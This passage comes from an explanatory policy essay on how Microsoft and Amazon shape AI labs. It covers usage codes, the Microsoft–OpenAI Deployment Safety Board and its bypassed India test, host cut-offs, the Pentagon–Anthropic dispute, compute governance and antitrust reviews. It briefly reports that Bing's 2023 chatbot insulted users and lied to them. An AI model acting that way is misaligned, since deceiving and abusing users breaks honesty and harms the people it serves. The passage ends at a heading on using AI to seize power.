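Microsoft has a second document with a similar name, the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. It binds customers rather than models, and it applies to OpenAI's models on Azure. The April 2025 version bars customers from using Microsoft's AI for social scoring, romantic chatbots, or facial recognition by state and local police in the United States. It also requires appropriate human oversight when an AI makes decisions that seriously affect a person's finances, job or rights. The insurer would therefore need people to supervise the agent that settles its claims.

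Under the Humanist Code, an MAI model is supposed to let people stop it. For an agent built on an OpenAI model, the customer is largely responsible for the human controls and has to make sure that people can monitor the agent, spot unusual behaviour and step in. OpenAI may well have trained its model to accept interruption too, but Microsoft doesn't set that rule. Microsoft can blame the customer if the customer builds the controls badly.

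Some of the wording is very broad. Customers may not use the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which an unfriendly reader could apply to an insurer that rejects a valid claim. Microsoft may, at its "sole discretion", remove access for customers it thinks have broken the rules, and the document describes no appeal. Microsoft can also change the rules, and customers must follow the latest version.

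Microsoft also reserves the right to limit what its services answer on sensitive topics or current events, even if the code doesn't prohibit the question. It probably wants this mainly to avoid embarrassment. But if a school system or newspaper relied on these services, Microsoft could narrow what the students or reporters there can ask without having to show that anyone had broken a rule.

On Bedrock, a customer who uses Claude accepts Anthropic's usage policy as well as Amazon's terms, so Anthropic can prohibit a use that Amazon allows. Azure has worked differently. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the US Defense Department had experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure while OpenAI's own policy banned military use. Microsoft and OpenAI both said that the policy had never applied to Microsoft's service. A lab's largest distributor can therefore offer its model under looser rules than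 the lab's own.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint board that checked OpenAI's models, called the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Staff prepared a file on the model's abilities, its risks and what they had done about those risks, and the board examined it. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product.

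This was a good design for its time. It came two years before the first well-known safety frameworks, and it made the model's developer and its seller look at the same evidence. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft didn't mention that it had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam. Microsoft first told The New York Times that GPT-4 had not been involved, and later confirmed that it had.

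OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. An employee asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, as she left a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said, in roughly these words, that people "just kind of completely ignored" the breach.

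The test probably did little direct harm, but it could have served as a warning. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have met a hostile version of the chatbot months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he wasn't happily married. It's hard to say which model was responsible, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing chat in India since late 2020 with "earlier models". OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 anyway, and it insulted users and lied to them. Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot's replies and then needed months to make long conversations possible again (Business Today, 2023).

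OpenAI's own leadership doesn't seem to have treated the board's approval as binding either. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers thought a new model could skip the board (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

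Microsoft's description of the board dates from 26 October 2023, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Three weeks later, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. The India test was one of the red flags that led to this, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Outsiders reading Microsoft's paper that October could not have known from it that anything was wrong.

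The board was weak because it couldn't make either company obey. Microsoft had the model on its own servers, so it could start a test without asking anybody. OpenAI could complain, but it had little leverage because Microsoft was its biggest investor and only cloud supplier. No outsider ruled on violations, and there was no announced penalty for them.

It isn't clear whether the board still exists. Neither company appears to have announced its end, and their summaries of their October 2025 and April 2026 contracts don't mention it. The board would be awkward now because Microsoft competes with OpenAI in frontier models, and a seat would give Microsoft an early look at a rival's product and perhaps a chance to delay it. OpenAI also sells through Amazon, which has no known seat. Amazon and Anthropic don't seem to have ever had a similar joint board.

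### When the host cuts somebody off

A cloud company's strongest sanction is to stop serving a customer. In an early example, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right, in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. It gave Parler about a day's notice, saying that the company had broken Amazon's terms by failing to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler asked a court to order Amazon to restore the service, but the judge refused, partly because the contract allowed the suspension. The site was offline for about a month.

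In Microsoft's best-known case, the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

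Microsoft alone made the decision. Smith based it on the company's standard terms of service, which he said do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. He said Microsoft had discussed the decision with the ministry, but the ministry had no independent body to appeal to. The people whose calls were on the servers had no formal role in the decision. They depended on journalists and on Microsoft employees who had protested for more than a year. Microsoft had fired some of those employees.

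The case supports letting hosts refuse service, because Microsoft stopped this use of Azure when no court or government was about to. It also shows how little a host may know about what its customers are doing. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the ministry's data, out of respect for customers' privacy. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people. The cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's first article. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its recordings within days of that article and had planned to take them to AWS.

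A refusal by one cloud company doesn't achieve much if the customer can go to another. Being able to switch protects customers who are doing something terrible as well as it protects those whose host is unfair.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic.

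Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do business with the military. If they had taken Hegseth's announcement literally, they would have had to stop selling Claude and supplying the computing Anthropic needs to train and run it. This would probably have put Anthropic out of business over a disagreement about two uses of its product.

The formal designation, in early March, was narrower. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the department, and keep working with Anthropic on anything unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon took a similar position. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

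Hegseth made the designation under procurement law meant to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems, and the hyperscalers' lawyers worked out how broadly it applied. Anthropic went to court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a second law. Bedrock and Foundry customers had no say. If Amazon's lawyers had read the designation more cautiously, a hospital that used Claude on Bedrock could have lost access through no fault of its own.

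The hyperscalers behaved well here, and they had a financial interest in doing so. Amazon had billions of dollars in Anthropic shares to protect, and all three companies made money from selling Claude. It's harder to know what they would have done for a small lab in which they had no stake, with their military contracts at risk.

A government can also act against the lab directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Fable 5 was back on the market in early July. Fortune (2026) reports that Smith thought the government was right to act on a real security concern but was regulating frontier AI without the tools to do so. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Without rules, businesses can't plan." He was right, but the same objection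 applies to Microsoft's own contract, which lets it cut customers off at its sole discretion.

### Cloud companies as regulators

Some researchers want to give cloud companies a formal role in enforcing AI law. Lennart Heim and colleagues made the most detailed proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They compare compute providers, the companies that rent out large amounts of computing, to banks, which have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments. They suggest four jobs for them:

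1. Secure the servers, so that thieves can't steal a model's weights.
2. Keep records of who is using very large amounts of computing.
3. Verify that customers are doing what they claim and following the rules.
4. Enforce the rules, if necessary by cutting a customer off.

Their main technical point is that a provider can do much of this without reading the customer's data. It already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. It can usually also tell whether the customer is training a model or running one for users, because training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with demand.

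Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, and each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is right at the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The provider could work this out from the bill. If the customer had never told a regulator about the model, the provider could.

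This would help most with developers who have no safety framework or who ignore the one they have. Every other protection against a dangerous model depends on the developer's honesty, at least until outsiders get access to the model. As with Suleyman's choke points, a government would have only a few companies to deal with. Those companies could also act fast, and stopping a training run halfway is far better than trying to recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

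A customer could get around the scheme by training for 15 days on Azure, then moving the half-finished model to AWS and training for another 15. Each provider would see only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Regulators could catch this by combining the records, but only if both providers report to them. A developer could also buy its own chips or go to a country that doesn't take part. Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme would need international cooperation.

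The proposal would also add to the hyperscalers' power. Keeping records would add the least, since they already have most of the information. Verification would add more, because it would give a provider an even better view of its rivals' plans. Enforcement would add the most, because a hyperscaler that competes with a lab would have a respectable reason to interrupt the lab's work. It would also have a motive to be lenient with a partner that brings it billions of dollars a year, which is at least as worrying.

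Microsoft has some stake in rules like these. In its 2023 paper for the British government, it supported a globally coordinated system of licences for developing and deploying highly capable models, in which licensees and regulators would share information closely. It may sincerely believe this would be safer, but big companies can also afford to comply with such a system much more easily than small ones.

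Governments would gain power too. In March 2026 the hyperscalers could read Hegseth's designation narrowly because they had no general duty to cut off an AI lab when an official told them to. A law requiring them to do so on vague grounds would have given him what he first announced. Later governments would also have that power, including ones that people who trust the current government may not trust.

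The case for the first two jobs is strong, and I expect most objections to them to be about privacy and cost rather than power. Verification and enforcement are worth having only if customers get more protection than they have today. The law would have to define the violation, and a public authority would have to order the cut-off, except perhaps in an emergency lasting a few days. The customer would need to know the reasons and be able to appeal to someone independent of both the cloud company and the authority. Banks work under roughly similar rules when they carry out a court's decision to freeze an account.

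Even then, the scheme would be hard to apply to the hyperscalers' own models, because it relies on the company that supplies the computing to report on a separate company that trains the model. When Microsoft trains an MAI model on its own servers, or Amazon trains one of its own models on AWS, there is no separate supplier to make the report.

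## What competition authorities have done about the partnerships

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union began looking into the partnerships in 2023 and 2024. They have learned a lot about how much influence the cloud companies have over the labs, but none has blocked a partnership or publicly ordered a company to change one.

### Influence without control

If Microsoft tried to buy OpenAI, it would have to tell competition authorities first, and they could try to block the purchase. A partnership is harder for them to deal with because it consists of ordinary contracts. Together, these contracts may let Microsoft influence OpenAI's biggest decisions, even though none of them alone amounts to a takeover.

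Merger law mostly applies when one company gains control of another, so a lot depends on what counts as control. Britain has one of the broadest definitions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces it, recognises three levels, described in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- **Material influence:** the investor can affect the other company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing a plan.
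- **De facto control:** the investor can determine that policy in practice, without a controlling interest.
- **Legal control:** the investor has a controlling interest.

The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor one of these levels of control or moves it to a higher one. An investor that puts in another $10 billion but stays at the same level hasn't created a new merger. The deal must also be big enough in Britain, and the CMA normally has only four months to act after the deal is completed or becomes public.

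European Union merger rules apply only when an investor gains "decisive influence", which is more than material influence and closer to the second rung. American law is broader in one way, because the authorities can challenge the purchase of even a small stake if it may substantially reduce competition. But they have to prove that in court, and companies don't have to notify the authorities before buying non-voting shares, such as those Amazon holds in Anthropic.

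### The American study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to hand over information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It demanded their contracts with each other, details of their regular meetings, and senior managers' papers on exclusivity and competition. The companies sent material until September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by its technology staff, came out the following January.

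These internal documents are better evidence than press releases, because managers mostly wrote them to make decisions rather than to persuade regulators. But the FTC had to protect trade secrets, so it usually writes that "at least one" cloud company had a certain right, and readers can't tell whether that company was Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

The staff found that the cloud companies' rights went well beyond owning shares:

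- At least one lab had to consult its partner on some matters, and at least one had to give advance notice of important decisions.
- At least one lab couldn't release a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers.
- At least one cloud company could see its lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.
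- At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. A company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- At least one cloud company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it.

The documents also show why the cloud companies wanted the partnerships. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another thought working with a lab was like having a crystal ball that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed years ahead. Another reason was to keep a leading lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips. One of the five companies worried about the cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

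The staff named three possible harms. The first is that a cloud company might supply chips to its partner and leave other developers without enough. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. This could be a sign of that harm, but chips were scarce everywhere that year, and a cloud company without a partner would also have turned customers away. The staff also asked whether the deals might concentrate scarce researchers in a few companies.

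Another possible harm is that a lab may find it too expensive to leave its cloud provider. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. OpenAI was much smaller then, and a lab that moved today would have far more software to adapt, but also far more engineers to do it.

The staff's last concern was that cloud companies could improve their own models using information about which models customers choose, what they pay and how a lab trains its models. The contracts and internal papers support this concern better than the other two because they show that at least some cloud companies received such information, though not how much it helped them.

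The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law or that any partnership had reduced competition. To do so, they would have needed evidence from rivals and customers, but they had asked only the five companies in the deals. They also couldn't say whether the discounts the labs received were unusual, because they hadn't collected the prices that other large customers negotiated.

#### What the commissioners disagreed about

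All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the report, but they disagreed about the section on possible harms. Lina Khan, the chair, was firmer about those harms than her staff. In the FTC's announcement, she said the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, thought the section was speculation. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism", since a quick study of three deals couldn't support broad conclusions. He had a point about the limits of the evidence, which the staff had admitted. But he also thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies didn't blunt that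 challenge by controlling AI developers.

His colleague Melissa Holyoak also dissented from that section. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she suggested that the FTC might later study whether contracts between cloud companies and labs lead to products that restrict free speech. This concern is about power over society, and it would apply even if the contracts made AI cheaper.

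Three days after writing his statement, Ferguson became the FTC's chair when Donald Trump returned to office. The study doesn't seem to have led to a case against any of the three partnerships. *Cloud and Competition Policy*, published by the law firm Troutman in August 2025, still called the report's significance uncertain.

The study also predates Amazon's investment in OpenAI and Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, and it covered each pair of companies separately. Two cloud companies that each own part of the same two labs raise different questions from one that owns part of a single lab, and the FTC hasn't published a study of this overlapping ownership.

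### Three British decisions

The CMA looked at more of these deals than any other authority. It closed each case at the first stage of review, for three different reasons.

| Deal | Date of decision | Was it a merger under British law? | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
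| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft had a lot of influence but not control |

#### Inflection

The CMA decided that hiring most of Inflection's staff and licensing its models could count as a merger, because the team and its knowledge were the important part of the business. Microsoft therefore couldn't avoid a review just by not buying the company itself, and the same may apply to similar deals in future.

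The CMA then decided that the deal had no realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a tiny share of users and had struggled to keep them, and the CMA didn't think Inflection's models put much competitive pressure on Microsoft or anyone else. The CMA was probably right about Inflection as it stood in early 2024. But it is hard to judge what a young lab might become, and a lab will nearly always look weak if a hyperscaler hires its staff early enough.

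The European Commission also wanted to review the deal, at the request of seven member states, although it was too small for the normal European rules. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in another case that countries couldn't refer deals to the Commission if they had no power to review them themselves, and the seven withdrew their requests.

#### Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither size threshold for a merger review. Anthropic's British revenue was below £70 million, and the two companies together didn't supply 25% of any relevant product or service in Britain.

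Anthropic would easily meet a revenue test today. The threshold has risen to £100 million, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review some deals in which only one company is large, if that company has a third of a British market and more than £350 million of British revenue. Amazon might well meet that test in cloud computing. But the deadline for reviewing the original investment has passed, and the CMA could act on a later one only if that investment gave Amazon a new level of influence. This would be hard to show because Amazon's shares in Anthropic still have no votes.

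#### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened this case on 8 December 2023, before the other two. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's directors had dismissed Sam Altman, whom they soon reinstated. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. It took 15 months to decide, and its decision is the most detailed public account of Microsoft's influence, even with many passages redacted.

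OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its account, describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it. OpenAI had a reason to complain, because the two companies were discussing its restructuring around then, but it may have had an equally good reason to keep quiet earlier.

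The CMA examined three sources of power:

1. **Investment and governance.** Microsoft had few formal rights, but its managers were in regular contact with OpenAI's, and it had used its position as the largest investor to exert considerable influence. On the other hand, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, mostly from others, and Microsoft had lost its observer seat on the board.
2. **Computing.** Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing let it put significant pressure on the lab and had made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. In January 2025, however, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity.
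3. **Licences and sales.** In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The plan didn't go ahead, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's models without that help. Apple also approached OpenAI that year about putting ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems in the end to have been content with a deal.

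The CMA also reviewed messages and documents from the week of Altman's dismissal. It decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had hardly spoken to the directors itself. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they weren't decisive. But the CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but couldn't dictate what it did. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, other suppliers and some customers of its own. The conclusion is reasonable, though the case was fairly close. The CMA said it gave particular weight to recent changes to the computing contract, which Microsoft had announced only six weeks before the decision. If the CMA had decided in 2023, when OpenAI could buy computing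 only from Microsoft, it might have found that Microsoft had control.

The CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but it had no power to act on that finding. Microsoft gained this influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI important, the four-month limit for reviewing the deal had long passed. Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its $10 billion investment in February 2023, but the CMA again didn't investigate, because it thought the level of influence hadn't changed.

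The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, because it had not assessed whether there were any.

Some critics thought politics had played a part. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that the British government had been pressing regulators to support economic growth. In January 2025 the government had also replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. This may have affected how willing the CMA was to stretch its powers. But the CMA's published reasons make sense without political pressure, and the European Commission had reached much the same view in 2024, when it decided that Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control of OpenAI.

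### The cloud market itself

Authorities can also regulate how a powerful company treats its customers, whether or not it has merged with anyone. This avoids the argument about control, and much of their activity since 2025 has been of this kind.

#### Britain

The CMA finished an inquiry into cloud services on 31 July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British market and substantial market power. Customers hardly ever switched, partly because each cloud works differently and partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data out. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also reports the CMA's finding that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google materially more for some of its business software than it charges customers who run the same software on Azure.

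Suppose a company's servers would cost $200 a month on AWS and $220 on Azure, and the Microsoft software it needs would cost $100 on AWS and $60 on Azure. The company would choose Azure because the total is $280 there and $300 on AWS, even though Amazon's servers are cheaper. Microsoft wouldn't have to improve its own servers to win the customer.

Microsoft and Amazon both objected to the report, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’*. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status lets the CMA set binding rules for a single company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking them. For Microsoft, the maximum would now be more than $30 billion, although no regulator is likely to fine it that much.

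On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations. Microsoft and Amazon had promised to cut or remove some egress fees and to make it easier to use several clouds together. The promises aren't binding (Tech Policy Press, *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*), and some of Amazon's further cooperation is at its own discretion (The Stack, *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*). Macfarlanes notes that outsiders have no formal part in the process and that the CMA would have to start a full investigation before it could impose anything. But the approach got some changes quickly, and a formal investigation could have taken most of a year before the CMA began writing rules.

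The CMA said in an October 2026 update, listed in its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), that both companies could do more even after these changes. On 19 November it asked developers for evidence about two technical obstacles to using several clouds: the systems that control who may access what, and Kubernetes, a popular program for running software across many machines.

The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software. It opened an investigation in May 2026 and on 16 October proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status. The proposal covers Windows, Microsoft's office software, security products, server software and databases (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026).

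This case could affect AI more than the merger reviews did. The CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other companies can compete fairly with Copilot. If the CMA required Microsoft to let a rival assistant read a user's documents and calendar as easily as Copilot does, OpenAI or Anthropic could sell directly to millions of office workers and depend a little less on Microsoft for customers. The requirement would not change Microsoft's stakes in the labs, its licence to OpenAI's models or its supply of computing.

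#### The European Union

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms, known as "gatekeepers". Microsoft and Amazon were already gatekeepers for other services, including Windows and Amazon's marketplace, but not for cloud computing. The law's automatic test is based on user numbers, with thresholds of 45 million people a month and 10,000 businesses a year. This works for a shopping site but not for a cloud service, where one corporate account may serve an entire bank. The Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds if an investigation finds that businesses depend on the company to reach their customers.

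A third investigation is about whether the law's existing duties suit cloud computing. Some of those duties were clearly designed for app stores and social networks.

Gatekeepers already have a duty not to use private data from their business customers to compete with them. If Azure became a gatekeeper, Microsoft would have to keep what it learned from OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of Azure away from the people who develop MAI models. This would address the harm for which the FTC had its best evidence, but the duty probably wouldn't cover the knowledge a lab hands over under a separate licence or research agreement.

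The Commission aimed to finish the first two investigations in about 12 months, so its target date has just passed. It isn't clear whether it has reached a decision. A new gatekeeper would have six months after the decision to comply, so any duties are very unlikely to apply before mid-2027.

#### The American inquiry into Microsoft

In late 2024 the FTC opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft that covers cloud computing, software licences, security products and AI. The inquiry began under FTC chair Lina Khan and continued under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. Press reports in early 2026 said the FTC had sent Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information, including questions about Microsoft's licences and how it bundles AI with Windows and Office.

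The FTC rarely comments on open inquiries, and it doesn't appear to have sued. In October 2026 American technology managers were still asking regulators to act. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which the managers said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra charges. These customers have a financial interest in the matter, but their complaint closely matches what the CMA found in Britain.

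A lawsuit over the partnerships would take years to resolve. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, won in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies in September 2025.

### The companies' defence

Microsoft and Amazon say their partnerships have increased competition. Before ChatGPT, Google had the most AI researchers, its own chips, enormous amounts of data and a search engine that almost everyone used. Microsoft told the European Commission in 2024 that these gave Google an advantage nobody else had. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars and thousands of chips to challenge Google, and Microsoft and Amazon provided much of both. When the CMA began its inquiry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, contrasted the partnership with Google's outright purchase of DeepMind.

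OpenAI and Anthropic now make the two leading models, and Google has had to work hard to keep up. The two labs probably would not both have got this far by 2026 without a cloud company's money. The FTC's staff found that cloud companies were by far their largest source of money and computing.

But the argument applies better to Microsoft and OpenAI than to Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic is an unusual challenger to Google because Google has also helped fund it, is one of its largest owners, and earns money when it succeeds.

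A hyperscaler that owns part of a competitor also has less reason to compete with it. Suppose that a customer brings $30 of profit to whichever company wins it. If Amazon's own model takes the customer from Claude, Amazon gains $30 but loses about $4.40 through its 14.6% stake in Anthropic, for a net gain of about $25.60. It also loses the fee it would have earned from selling Claude. If Amazon converted its notes and owned 23.6%, the loss on its stake would be about $7. These effects are small and don't stop Amazon from competing, but they get bigger if every large cloud company owns part of every leading lab.

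The deals may make the cloud market less competitive even if they help new models compete with Google's. A lab that promises one cloud company $100 billion has less to spend with smaller ones. The authorities would have to weigh the benefit to competition between models against the harm to competition between cloud companies, and none has published such a comparison.

The companies also argue that labs can now switch clouds. Amazon says Anthropic has always been free to work with other providers, and OpenAI has signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon since Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. This is strong evidence that a leading lab can add a supplier, but much weaker evidence that it can leave one, because both labs owe their existing suppliers very large minimum payments and the new contracts came on top of the old ones.

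The biggest labs also aren't typical, because they can hire hundreds of engineers to make their software run on several kinds of chip, and every cloud company wants their business. The CMA found that ordinary customers almost never switch cloud providers. A lab the size of Inflection, which had 70 people, is probably more like an ordinary customer.

The authorities may deserve some credit for OpenAI's new freedom. Microsoft gave up its seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were asking about it, and reduced its control over OpenAI's computing shortly before the CMA decided the case. OpenAI also needed far more chips than Microsoft could supply, probably the main reason for the second change. But an inquiry gives a company a reason to make concessions early and gives the lab a chance to complain to the regulator.

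### What competition law can reach

Competition law works best on problems that customers or rivals could describe in a complaint. If Microsoft charged Amazon's customers too much for Windows Server, refused to let a rival assistant work with Word, or tried to buy OpenAI, an authority could define the market, estimate the harm and order a remedy. It could also act against an agreement between Microsoft and Amazon to divide the AI labs between them or fix the price of chips.

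A court can sometimes also order a company to sell its stakes in AI labs. In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked the judge in the Google search case to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help its larger competitors. The department dropped the request in March 2025, after seeing evidence that banning such investments could have unintended consequences. The department could make this request only because the court had already found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and no court has made such a finding about Microsoft or Amazon in AI.

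Political power is much harder for competition authorities to address. When Congress passed the first American antitrust law in 1890, Senator John Sherman said that a people who wouldn't accept a king in politics shouldn't accept one over production and trade. But since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. A company that offers cheap and excellent AI could make governments depend on it without harming consumers in any of these ways.

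American antitrust law also protects most lobbying, even when a company lobbies to hurt a competitor. If a cloud company persuaded officials to restrict a rival lab's models, the lab would normally have no antitrust case, however much it lost. This protection is reasonable because people and companies should be able to talk to their government, but it lets a company use its political influence in ways that it couldn't use its prices.

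Competition law might not restrict sole access to a very capable AI at all. Suppose Microsoft trained a model that could do the work of its best researchers, kept it inside the company and used it to develop better chips, software and medicines. Microsoft would not have merged with another company or excluded anyone by contract. There would be no market for the model, because Microsoft wouldn't sell it. In most countries a company may legally become dominant by making a better product, and American courts very rarely force a company to share what it has built.

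European courts are somewhat more willing to order a dominant company to share something. They can do so if others can't compete without it, if the refusal would eliminate competition, and if the company has no good reason to refuse. Microsoft could say that sharing such a model would be dangerous, and it might be right, but a judge with no expertise in AI would have to decide whether the danger was real. Suleyman's idea of containment often requires limiting an important technology to fewer companies, which conflicts with competition authorities' usual aim of widening access.

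Competition law can even discourage companies from cooperating on safety. If Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models for six months of testing, the agreement might make everyone safer, but competitors would also be agreeing to keep products off the market, which is close to what a cartel does. Authorities often tolerate joint safety standards, and a government could exempt the agreement or require the delay. Without such government action, the companies' lawyers would probably advise them to be very careful about what they promised each other.

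Competition authorities can be too slow even where the law clearly applies. The CMA's cloud inquiry began in October 2023. More than three years later, it has not led to a binding order on Microsoft or Amazon, and Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their contract three times since it began. Such delays are tolerable in a market that changes slowly, because an authority can still lower prices or break up a company afterwards. But if one company used AI to get so far ahead that governments depended on it, a remedy might come too late to be enforced.

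## What a safety framework would need in order to cover its owner's power

Competition law might never cover a company that keeps a very capable model to itself. A safety framework seems better suited to this case, because the people who apply it know what a model can do months before any outsider does. But Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks both start from a model's abilities, while a company's power over AI also comes from its shares, contracts and chips.

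### Why the thresholds miss it

Suppose Microsoft rates one of its models medium for every tracked capability. Three governments then agree to run their tax offices on it, and the only other lab that could have supplied them signs a ten-year contract to run entirely on Azure. Microsoft is now much more powerful, but if it repeated the tests it would get the same ratings, because the model hasn't changed.

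Microsoft lets its assessors consider "societal and institutional factors" outside the model, so they could ask who would control the model. But they use those factors to judge how dangerous a tracked capability is, and no rating depends on ownership.

Microsoft could also add power concentration to its list of risks, as it added loss of control and manipulation in 2026. It looks for new risks through research, incident reports and conversations with outside experts. A risk qualifies only if it threatens national security, or public safety on a large scale. That would include a coup but not Microsoft's hold over office software, which the company would leave to its general rules for AI. Those rules are mostly about how products behave.

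### How a few people could use AI to seize power

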